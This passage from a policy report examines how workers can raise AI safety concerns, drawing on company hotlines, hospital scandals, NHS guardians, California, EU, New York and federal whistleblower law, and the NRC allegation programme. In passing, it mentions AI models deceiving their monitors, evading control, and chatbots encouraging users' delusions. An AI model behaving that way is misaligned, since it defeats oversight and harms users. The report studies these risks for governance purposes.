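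A report about a faulty safety test most resembles a complaint about product quality, and those complaints took a median of 36 days to close. At that pace, if the researcher filed a hotline report ten days before the launch, her company would finish its inquiry almost four weeks after releasing the model. Employees also typically took eight days to report an incident, or five if it concerned environment, health and safety.

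Companies substantiated only 16% of retaliation complaints. Most of these complaints may have been mistaken, or companies may be reluctant to find against their own managers. Because companies judge the complaints against themselves, the figure is consistent with either explanation.

### Bristol and Chester

Patients can die while hospital managers consider a report. Stephen Bolsin joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary as a consultant anaesthetist in 1988 and came to believe that too many babies were dying after heart surgery. In August 1990 he wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, about the death rate. Roylance regarded clinical results as a matter for the clinicians. The most powerful clinician was James Wisheart, the senior heart surgeon and later also medical director, so complaints about the surgery tended to end up with one of the surgeons. Bolsin then collected figures with a colleague,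 Andrew Black, and showed them to other doctors. The magazine *Private Eye* wrote about the unit in 1992, but the operations continued.

On 11 January 1995 the doctors met to discuss whether a second surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, should operate on a small boy named Joshua Loveday. Bolsin objected, but the group decided to go ahead, and the boy died during the operation the next day. Two outside specialists reviewed the unit that February, four and a half years after Bolsin's letter. In 1998, after Bolsin had moved to Australia, the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found Wisheart, Dhasmana and Roylance guilty of serious professional misconduct.

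In *Learning from Bristol* (July 2001), the public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy estimated that between 30 and 35 more babies under one year old had died after heart surgery at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. All of those deaths came after Bolsin's first letter. The inquiry blamed a "club culture" in which a few people held too much power, and found that no outside body had clear responsibility for checking the quality of the surgery. A unit that performs few operations will have some bad years by chance, and surgeons can reasonably say that their patients were unusually ill, so Bolsin's colleagues were not simply hiding the truth. But ruling out chance takes time, and the hospital went on operating while the doctors disagreed about the figures.

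Senior doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital raised concerns in 2015 and 2016 about Lucy Letby, a nurse on the neonatal unit, but the police heard nothing until May 2017, according to Tyler, in *The Thirlwall Inquiry Report*. Courts later convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. A public inquiry chaired by Lady Justice Thirlwall found in September 2026 that earlier action would have saved some of the babies and that clinicians who raised concerns were themselves investigated, according to *Thirlwall Inquiry Report Published* (2026), a summary by Bond Turner, a law firm that represented families.

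The hospital had a policy on speaking out and a department for patient safety. Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, another law firm's summary, explains why they did not help. The hospital did not enter the deaths in its risk register until July 2016, a year after the problem became apparent, and it then scored the risk to its reputation above the risk to patients. The board did not routinely receive information about neonatal deaths. The hospital also had no protocol for suspected deliberate harm, so managers had to decide for themselves how certain they needed to be before calling the police. The inquiry concluded that "Once suspicion of harm is reported in good faith, managers and leaders must act."

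### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

After a 2015 review by the lawyer Sir Robert Francis, the National Health Service (NHS) in England introduced Freedom to Speak Up Guardians to give hospital staff someone to turn to outside the chain of command. It also introduced a National Guardian's Office to train and support them. A guardian listens to a worker in confidence, takes the concern to someone who can deal with it, and makes sure the worker hears back. Guardians can press for an answer, but they cannot halt an operation or overrule a manager. More than 1,500 of them work in the NHS and other health organisations, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026).

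Guardians handled 38,158 cases in the year to March 2025, up from 7,087 in the year to March 2018. In the following six months they handled 18,113, about the same as in that period a year earlier. Only 17.0% of these cases involved patient safety or quality, while 41.6% involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour (a case can count under more than one heading). Workers stayed anonymous in 12.2% of cases, a far smaller share than on company hotlines, perhaps because it is easier to trust a person than a web form. In 2.6% of cases, workers indicated that they had suffered for speaking up.

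Of the 5,304 workers who gave feedback in that period, 74.1% said they would speak up again. But most cases produced no feedback, and people who had a bad experience may not have wanted to give any. The NHS's annual staff survey also includes people who never approached a guardian, and its results are less favourable. In 2025, 71.1% of staff felt safe raising a concern about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% trusted their employer to address it. The survey's overall score for speaking up fell to its lowest level in five years.

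*Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians' in NHS Acute and Mental Health Trusts in England* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022) found that hospitals had set up the role so differently that comparing guardians' effectiveness would mean little without accounting for those differences. Many guardians lacked the time to respond properly to concerns or to learn from them. In 2026, the Thirlwall Inquiry repeated the point about time. The number of cases therefore shows that staff want someone to talk to, but nobody has shown how much safer guardians have made patients.

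The National Guardian's Office closed on 30 June 2026, after a government-commissioned review recommended moving its work elsewhere. Guardians remain, and the standard NHS contract still requires them. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* describes the new arrangements. NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, now collects the data, hosts the training and advises guardians. Each hospital is responsible for its own guardian, and the Care Quality Commission checks on this during inspections. The Office's independent reviews of speaking up have ended. Some people consulted feared that guardians would hesitate to seek advice from a body that also acts as a regulator, and experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that the change would have a "chilling effect" on staff.

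### What makes a response more likely

Researchers know more about why health workers speak up than about why managers respond. *Speaking Up for Patient Safety by Hospital-Based Health Care Professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) reviewed 26 studies. Staff were more likely to speak up when the risk to the patient was clear, when leaders were receptive, and when they expected that speaking up would be safe and make a difference. Ambiguity and fear of looking incompetent kept them quiet. The effect of ambiguity is a problem for AI safety researchers, whose most important doubts may be about tests that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

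*Interventions Promoting Employee "Speaking-Up" within Healthcare Workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) reviews 34 studies of programmes to encourage healthcare staff to speak up. Most of the studies had inconclusive results. Where researchers explained why a programme had succeeded or failed, they pointed to hierarchy, relations between professions, and whether staff felt safe, so training staff to speak up does little if their superiors don't want to listen.

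A more promising approach is to decide beforehand what will happen when someone raises a concern. Under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff who fear that a patient is deteriorating can call a helpline to trigger a rapid review of the patient's care. Hospital staff made 1,781 such calls between September 2024 and February 2026, and 61% of them helped to identify acute deterioration, according to EIN Presswire's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months*, an NHS press release. The figures do not measure how many of these patients the ward would have treated in time anyway. The NHS is expanding the scheme even though 39% of the calls did not identify acute deterioration, because an unnecessary review does little harm compared with a missed emergency.

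Martha's Rule differs from the Bristol case in several ways that probably matter. A caller's worry is enough to start a review, without any proof. The question is also narrow, and a clinician can answer it quickly by examining the patient. At Bristol, Bolsin had to persuade colleagues that a whole programme of surgery was unsafe, and the people who could stop it included the surgeons whose work he was questioning. Internal reporting is therefore most likely to work when the recipient did not make the decision at issue, has the power to act on the answer, and can check the concern before it is too late to act. Making a hotline more welcoming will not make up for the lack of any of these conditions.

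An AI company could meet these conditions for some concerns. For example, it could promise that a credible report of an invalid safety test will always lead to a rerun by another team before launch. The company could confirm such a report from its logs in an afternoon. But a claim that the company is training models too fast couldn't be settled by checking logs, and the executives who would receive it set the pace of training.

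### From personnel complaints to technical danger

Most of the evidence on hotlines concerns problems unlike urgent AI risks. In Stubben and Welch's data, 54.9% of reports were about human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination, 15.7% about business integrity, 11.8% about misuse of company assets, and only 8.1% about workplace safety. An investigator can settle many personnel complaints by interviewing people and comparing their answers with a policy. A report that a model might deceive its monitors concerns something that may never happen, and the company may have no rule against releasing the model anyway. It is unclear what would count as substantiating such a report, so an AI company should not expect about 44% of its safety reports to turn out to be right.

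Lawsuits and fines are also poor measures of the harm that matters here. They follow from injuries and offences that the law already recognises, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers can arise without anyone breaking the law. A catastrophe that is unlikely in any one year would hardly show up in a comparison of lawsuits over three years, even if internal reports made it much less likely. Discovery can also be slow. Frauds discovered through tips had lasted a median of 17 months, according to Association of Certified Fraud Examiners figures cited by Soltes, compared with 24 months for those detected by external auditors. Even 17 months would be far too slow for a model release.

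Other findings should apply better to AI companies because they do not depend on what a report is about. Phone lines fail and anonymous reporters become hard to reach in any industry. Workers without secure jobs also have particular reasons to keep quiet. In a review by the National Guardian's Office, 60.4% of temporary NHS workers felt they had no voice, and many feared losing future shifts if they complained. Contractors who test models for AI companies probably have similar concerns.

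The hospital cases are the better guide to a technical dispute, in which an expert with incomplete data challenges a more powerful colleague. But Bolsin could compare Bristol's death rate with those of other hospitals that performed the same operations, and each operation added to the evidence. A developer with a new kind of model has no such record, and might have no chance to collect one after the worst outcomes. Its managers would have to act on the quality of an AI researcher's argument, before they had data on the harm.

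## Reporting an AI risk to a government authority

A government official who receives a worker's report has no product launch to protect, had no part in the work being questioned, and may be able to compel the company to answer questions. But officials start with far less information than the worker's colleagues and have to get most of the rest from the company. In many places they also have no power to stop a model.

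### From intake to a legal power

Suppose the researcher with the invalid test writes to an authority ten days before the launch. Agencies organise their work differently, but her report has to pass through roughly six steps.

1. Intake: staff receive the report by hotline, web form or letter and record it. She should put the release date in the first line, because they may not realise that a launch makes the matter urgent.
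2. Confidentiality: the authority limits who can see her name, and any detail that would give her away.
3. Triage: an official decides whether the report falls within the authority's remit and how soon to look at it. A report that quotes the promise the company is about to break is easier to place than one that calls the model unsafe.
4. Technical assessment: someone with expertise judges whether the mistake matters. Here, that person has to understand why a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do.
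5. Contact with the company: the authority asks for logs, model versions and an explanation.
6. Use of a legal power: officials demand documents, test the model themselves, seek a fine or, in a few places, restrict the model.

The company may act at the fifth step, before the sixth. If an attorney general asks which version of the model the team tested, the company's lawyers have a strong reason to delay the launch until someone can answer. But this step also puts her anonymity at the greatest risk, because only a handful of people knew about the error. The authority could protect her by requesting the records of every dangerous-capability test, not just hers. It would then need staff who could find the error in a much larger set of records.

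The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Who receives the report | Who has protection | What the report may concern | Power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | State attorney general or a federal authority | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | No clear power |
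| European Union | AI Office or a national authority | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The Commission can seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| New York (general law) | Any public body | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | None under this law |
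| United States (federal) | No designated recipient for AI dangers | Nobody specifically for AI | Depends on other statutes | No general power |

### California

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority, and from using a contract to prevent such a report. The researcher is probably a covered employee, because her job is to assess critical safety risks. An engineer who maintains the training cluster and notices that someone has switched off the security logs might not be, even though he has seen something just as serious.

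Critics argue that the late amendments removing contractors narrowed the protection too far, since contractors have less job security than staff and may be testing the same models. The engineer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency. That law would cover a report that the company had violated SB 53, but not a report of a danger that broke no law.

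The danger must also be very large. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Nobody needs to have been hurt yet, and the worker needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger. But some grave harms don't happen in a single incident. The Legal 500 gives the example of chatbots that encourage users' delusions, which can contribute to mental health crises. Even a thousand such crises might not meet the threshold if each arose from a separate conversation.

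The list of recipients also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports from developers, so a covered employee who wants to report a danger should write to the attorney general. The attorney general's whistleblower hotline accepts these reports, but it was set up for all kinds of legal violations, and SB 53 does not require the office to hire anyone who can assess a dangerous-capability test. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The first summary should give some idea of whether workers use this route.

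### The European Union

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 it opened an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a company that provides such a model. They can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the Office can still send them questions and updates through the tool.

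The tool was available for more than eight months before the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. Article 87 of the Act extends the Directive to these reports only from 2 August 2026. Until then, the Directive protected a worker only if the same facts also breached rules in an area it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

The Directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Feedback means telling the person who made the report what the authority has done or plans to do, and why. The investigation may take much longer. These duties fall on national authorities, so they do not clearly bind the AI Office. A worker who reports to the Office still has the same protection against retaliation as one who reports to a national authority.

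The Directive protects reports of breaches, and it may cover more than California's danger standard because the AI Act makes many dangerous practices breaches of the law. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to test them by state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models adequately against theft. If the researcher worked in Paris, she could report that her company was about to rely on an invalid test without having to argue that 50 people might die. She would need only reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true.

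A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool too, but she probably could not enforce a European protection against a Californian employer. SB 53 might not help her either, because the AI Office is neither the state attorney general nor a federal authority. Most employees of American developers may therefore be unable to report safely to the recipient with the strongest powers.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern models on the EU market, so it is much less clear that they cover a model used only inside a company's offices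 in California.

### New York

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, covers more dangers than SB 53, although it does not mention AI. It protects workers who report an activity that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and the worker's job need not involve safety. Until an amendment took effect in January 2022, workers had to show that the employer had actually broken a law. That requirement would have excluded most of the concerns in the Right to Warn letter.

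Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger. The law protects people who report, but it does not require any official to investigate the report.

### Danger and illegality

Most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues point out that legislators tend to write such laws after a disaster, as they did with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron fraud and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. By then they know which conduct to forbid. With AI, employees may recognise a danger years before legislators write a rule against it. A company can train a model that deceives its monitors, or shorten its safety tests by half, without necessarily breaking any American law.

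The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 already protects most federal civil servants who report a "substantial and specific danger", but it doesn't cover employees of private companies. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. In a case brought by the former chief of the US Park Police, who had spoken publicly about a shortage of officers, a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the potential harm was.

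AI workers would have a strong case on the last of these factors and a weaker one on the first two. The researcher cannot say how likely it is that the model could help someone build a weapon, because the failed test was supposed to measure that. An employer could argue that the danger is too speculative because it depends on a chain of unlikely events. She would do better to describe what is already certain, which is that the company is about to release a model without knowing whether it has a dangerous ability the company itself chose to test for.

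The illegality standard is reasonable in one respect: a regulator can compare conduct with a rule, while two competent engineers may disagree about whether something is dangerous. If every such disagreement could become a protected report, managers might hesitate to dismiss anyone who had lost an argument about risk. The words "substantial and specific" are meant to limit this and should exclude a general complaint that the company is moving too fast. But they also exclude some warnings that may be right, since a gradual erosion of safety practice is hard to describe as a specific danger until something has gone wrong.

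Federal law gives a worker immunity for disclosing a trade secret to a government official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who sends an authority test logs containing trade secrets is therefore safer if she can name the law she believes the company is breaking. If she can name only a danger, the company could threaten to sue her over the logs even if a law against retaliation protects her job.

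### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bipartisan US Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would extend a danger standard to AI workers in the private sector. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and it would protect two kinds of report. One is a report of an "AI security vulnerability", which is any lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology at or beyond the state of the art. A worker could therefore report unprotected model weights without having to show that a theft would endanger anyone.

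The second kind concerns an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, as well as "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues describe this as protection for disclosing a danger, but the bill's wording is slightly narrower, because the violation is the failure to respond. If the researcher wrote to Congress within an hour of finding the faulty test, her employer could argue that it had not yet had time to respond. Her manager's decision to ship first and retest later gives her a much stronger case. The bill does not require workers to report internally first, but a cautious lawyer might advise it because of this definition.

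Protected reports would include those made to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. Reports to the press or independent evaluators would not be protected. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and take the case to a federal court if the department had not decided it within 180 days. A worker who won would receive reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

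The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so it would not necessarily resolve the trade-secret problem. It also creates no office to receive reports and gives no agency new power over a model. A worker could choose among dozens of federal recipients without knowing which had anyone able to read a test log. Members of Congress may be somewhat better prepared than before. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to act as a rapid-response body after AI incidents, drawing on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community. The caucus would still have no power to order a company to stop.

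Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the House version the same day. Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, reports that 22 groups supported the bill in writing to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. As of June 2026, the Senate had taken no recorded action on the bill since sending it to that committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

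Grassley has since tried two faster routes. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them. In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill did not become law, and The Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill. If neither version passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the protections.

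### Federal bills and the state laws

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains no clause on state law, so it would add to the protections in California and New York. The federal bills that regulate frontier developers are a greater threat to SB 53. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. The draft's own whistleblower section protected only reports of violations of federal AI law. If courts had read the override to include SB 53's employment provisions, the draft would have replaced Californian workers' protection for reporting dangers with protection for reporting violations of that law. New York's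 section 740 would have stayed in force because it applies to employers in general.

The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They put the rules for frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July without any whistleblower protection. Yet the bill would set up a confidential incident-reporting system that members of the public could also use. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, argues that employees could therefore report a danger to the government but "they just can't keep their job afterward". This claim is too strong for New York, where the general law would still apply, but it may be right for workers in states that protect only reports of illegal conduct.

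The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas, so SB 53's ban on retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger would arguably survive. But SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has violated it, and this protection would lose most of its value if the developer's duties under SB 53 disappeared. That would badly affect the researcher, because her strongest argument is that the developer broke a promise in its safety framework.

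This version may never become law. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In the Senate, negotiators have discussed a separate measure that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order does not itself repeal a state law.

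The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want one national standard instead of fifty. The case for one standard is stronger for audits and incident reports, where a developer might have to file different documents in each state, than for whistleblower protection, where a company can comply with every state's ban on retaliation by not retaliating. States also have reason to keep their freedom to experiment. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who objected to a three-year override by saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". He plans to reintroduce a state bill that would protect AI employees who disclose problems.

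### Whether officials could use a report

Even a worker with full legal protection may doubt that reporting is worth the trouble. In the survey that Ganz and Koch cite, no respondent had much confidence that government would understand a concern and act on it. Without a sample size, that could mean a dozen people or several hundred. Employees who answer a survey from an organisation that supports whistleblowers may also be more worried or more sceptical than their colleagues, and probably few of them have dealt with a regulator. The result is weak evidence about what officials can do, but it still matters because people who expect officials not to understand them are less likely to report.

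The federal government's main AI testing group is a centre in the Department of Commerce, originally named the US AI Safety Institute and renamed twice since. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that the new Congress will ask how recent changes in the centre's leadership and staffing have affected its capacity and independence. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. Higher pay would help the centre recruit, though it would hardly match what a frontier developer offers. The centre would also need a formal way for agencies to refer workers' reports that they cannot assess. A state attorney general with no AI staff could then get a second opinion in days.

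The FRONTIER Act would rely more on outside expertise. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. Its assessors would understand a faulty test far more quickly than a general investigator, but the developer would be paying them. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether these organisations remained independent of the industry.

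The bill would also give the secretary a power the federal government now lacks, to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect based on a preliminary judgement and last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer could also demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

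The power to suspend a model over an imminent danger would help a worker who had seen a model escape its controls. It would help the researcher less, because an invalid test leaves the danger unknown, and she would find it hard to show that the danger is imminent. An official might therefore decline to suspend the model, even though the missing result is the reason the company should wait. A narrower power to delay a release until the developer had repeated a required test would help her more. Officials could use it without deciding whether the model was dangerous, and the release would be delayed by days instead of months.

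According to Reuters, Senate negotiators have discussed another approach, which would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test a developer's products and demand proof that the developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty to take such steps would let people report many dangers as breaches, much as Article 55 does in Europe. It would also give officials a reason to ask for the researcher's test logs before anyone had shown that the model could cause a catastrophe. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI.

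Until officials have more expertise and stronger powers, much depends on how a worker writes the report. To assess a claim that a model might help to build a biological weapon, the authority needs a biologist, an AI specialist and access to the model. An ordinary investigator can question the company the same afternoon if the worker instead reports that the company committed in its framework to testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, that her team tested the version that does, and that the logs will confirm this.

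## How outside reporting works in nuclear power and aviation

Authorities in nuclear power and aviation already have engineers on staff, access to the site, and the power to stop operations, which are much of what an AI regulator would need to use the researcher's report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has long run a programme for workers' concerns. American aviation has tried several other designs, including one in which reports go to a body that cannot punish anyone. Both industries have had serious failures while an outside channel was open.

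### The nuclear allegation programme

The NRC uses the term *allegation* for an unverified claim that something is improper or inadequate in an activity it regulates. Employees, contractors and members of the public can make one by phoning a hotline, writing, or speaking to any NRC employee. Staff can also open a case because of a newspaper story or social media post. Complaints about the agency's own staff go to its inspector general, according to the NRC's *Allegations* page.

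NRC staff follow the manual *Management of Allegations* (2024), which sets no minimum threshold for accepting a concern and does not require the concern to describe a breach of the rules. For example, a worker can report that managers discourage people from raising problems, although no regulation lets the NRC issue a violation for that. Most laws that might protect an AI worker cover a narrower range of concerns.

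The NRC's fact sheet *Backgrounder on Allegations* encourages workers to tell their employer first, because the operator has primary responsibility for safety. But the agency also takes reports directly, so workers are not required to go to their employer first.

Staff first check whether the concern involves an *overriding safety issue*, which is an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both. If it does, managers can act before any committee meets. They normally phone the operator, ask it to investigate and fix the problem promptly, and confirm the request in writing. Other concerns follow a slower timetable.

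| Step | Normal time limit |
|---|---|
| The employee who received the concern passes it to an allegation coordinator | 5 days |
| A review board decides how serious it is and who will look into it | 30 days from receipt |
| The NRC sends the worker a letter restating the concern | 30 days from receipt |
| Staff finish evaluating a concern that is not complex and involves no wrongdoing or retaliation | 6 months (a goal) |
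| The NRC updates the worker if the case is still open | Every 180 days |

On this timetable, the review board might first discuss the researcher's faulty test almost three weeks after the launch. She would do better to argue that the test involved an overriding safety issue, because the definition includes potential threats and she would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The manual also directs staff to evaluate an allegation before any licensing decision it affects. An AI authority could adopt a similar rule for launches, but the United States does not currently require a licence to launch a model, so there is no official decision for the report to delay.

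### When a concern goes back to the operator

The NRC often asks the operator to look into a worker's concern about its plant. The operator can reach the equipment, records and staff faster than an inspector can, and it may learn something about why the worker went to the NRC. AI companies claim the same advantage for internal reporting, but the nuclear operator has to answer to a regulator that can check its work. The operator must explain who did the review, how independent they were, and how they chose the people and records to examine. NRC staff then verify at least part of the answer, for example by checking that a procedure the operator cites exists and applies. If the review is poor, they can ask for another or send inspectors.

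The NRC generally does not ask the operator when:

- the request would reveal who made the report, unless that person accepts the risk;
- it could compromise an investigation or inspection;
- the allegation concerns senior managers or the people who would receive the request;
- another government agency supplied the information and objects to sharing it.

These exceptions address the main weaknesses of internal channels. An AI authority with the same rules would probably not send the researcher's report to her company without her agreement, because the details could identify her. But the exceptions do not apply to an overriding safety issue, where the danger is urgent enough that the NRC will contact the operator even if this identifies the worker.

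In ordinary cases, only staff who need a worker's name receive it. Under the manual, managers can share the name with inspectors who need it to evaluate the concern, so the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* goes slightly too far when it says that even the inspectors on a case do not know the source. Inspectors write up a problem without mentioning that anyone reported it, and the agency will neither confirm nor deny to the operator that a particular person reported it.

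The NRC may also have to disclose a name to a court, to Congress or under freedom of information law, and its investigators can disclose one to pursue deliberate wrongdoing. It always discloses the name when it investigates a complaint of retaliation, because it could not otherwise ask the employer about its treatment of that person. Staff must tell workers about these limits. If staff can see an anonymous caller's phone number, they record it and are supposed to tell the caller. A worker who wants to stay anonymous is safer using a phone that isn't her own.

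POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, has criticised the programme for involving workers mainly at the beginning and end of a case. A technical concern may need more contact, since an inspector who misunderstands it could spend months examining the wrong thing.

### How many allegations the NRC confirms

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, compared with 268 in 2023, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Each allegation usually contains one to three concerns. Over the previous five years, the agency substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear materials. In 2024, it substantiated 18% of reactor concerns.

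These rates do not measure how many workers told the truth. Staff sometimes confirm the facts in a report but count the concern as unsubstantiated because they conclude that the facts do not amount to a safety problem. They also close concerns that they lack the information to settle. The rate for reactors is about half the 44% at the median company in NAVEX's hotline data, perhaps because plants resolve their clearer problems internally and the NRC receives the disputed ones.

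In March 2002 the NRC set a goal of closing 70% of technical allegations that needed no immediate action within 150 days, 90% within 180 days and all within 360 days. In fiscal year 2024 it closed 90% of allegations within 150 days and all within 360, according to the NRC's *Annual Performance Report*. That report lists 311 allegations, compared with 261 in another count. The two counts cover different twelve-month periods and may include different kinds of case.

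As with company hotlines, the time taken to close a case does not measure the response time, because a case can stay open for months after a repair while staff check the work and write to the worker. The NRC's figures do not show how quickly operators remove a danger, so it is unclear how well the programme performs in the cases most like an urgent AI risk.

### Employee concerns programmes

Most problems at a nuclear plant never become allegations. Workers enter them in the corrective action programme, the plant's system for recording faults, ranking them by importance and tracking repairs. The NRC doesn't treat a problem already in this system as an allegation unless someone claims that the operator is handling it badly. A worker who doesn't trust her managers can also use the plant's employee concerns programme, an office that takes reports outside the chain of command. NRC inspectors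 review these programmes and ask workers whether they would use them.

Internal and external reporting can therefore be compared, which is rarely possible elsewhere. The NRC counts the allegations it receives from people who work at each plant and looks more closely when the number is unusually high for a plant of that size, as it was at two plants in 2024. A high number may mean that staff have stopped trusting the internal channel.

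At Saint Lucie in Florida, allegations from workers rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, when the median for an operating plant was 3. After interviewing about 75 people in the operations department, NRC assessors concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through the chain of command. The 12 people inspectors interviewed in other departments felt free to speak up, but most hesitated to use the employee concerns programme. Its staff had also noticed more concerns from operations, but none about retaliation. The NRC received six complaints of retaliation in 2024 and closed them all as unsubstantiated. Without the outside channel, the company might have noticed that operators were unhappy but not that some feared their managers.

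At Quad Cities in Illinois, allegations rose from 3 to 11. Inspectors spoke to 179 people there and found that workers felt able to raise concerns. A high count is a reason to investigate a plant, but not proof that its internal channels have failed. A low count is just as ambiguous. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which counts all outside sources, records 21 allegations about Saint Lucie in 2024, 3 in 2025 and 2 in the first half of 2026. Managers may have changed their behaviour, or workers may have decided that they had made their point.

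The NRC updates its allegation figures for each named plant every month, including how many allegations are open and how many it has substantiated. An authority that received AI workers' reports could use the NRC's method to test a company's hotline, by asking why so many of its staff were reporting outside the company. But it would have to be careful about publishing the results. The NRC withholds figures for most small licensees because an employer with few staff could more easily guess who had complained, and an AI company could do the same with a small safety team.

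### Millstone

In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer who worked on the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, noticed that staff refuelling its oldest reactor were moving all of the fuel into a storage pool. The plant's licensing documents assumed that they would normally move about a third of it, and only after letting it cool for 250 hours. Staff had sometimes begun after 65 hours. Spent fuel needs constant cooling, and Galatis worried that the pool's cooling system would not cope with the full load if some of the equipment failed. Waiting the full 250 hours would have lengthened each shutdown, and TIME put the cost of replacement power at about $500,000 a day.

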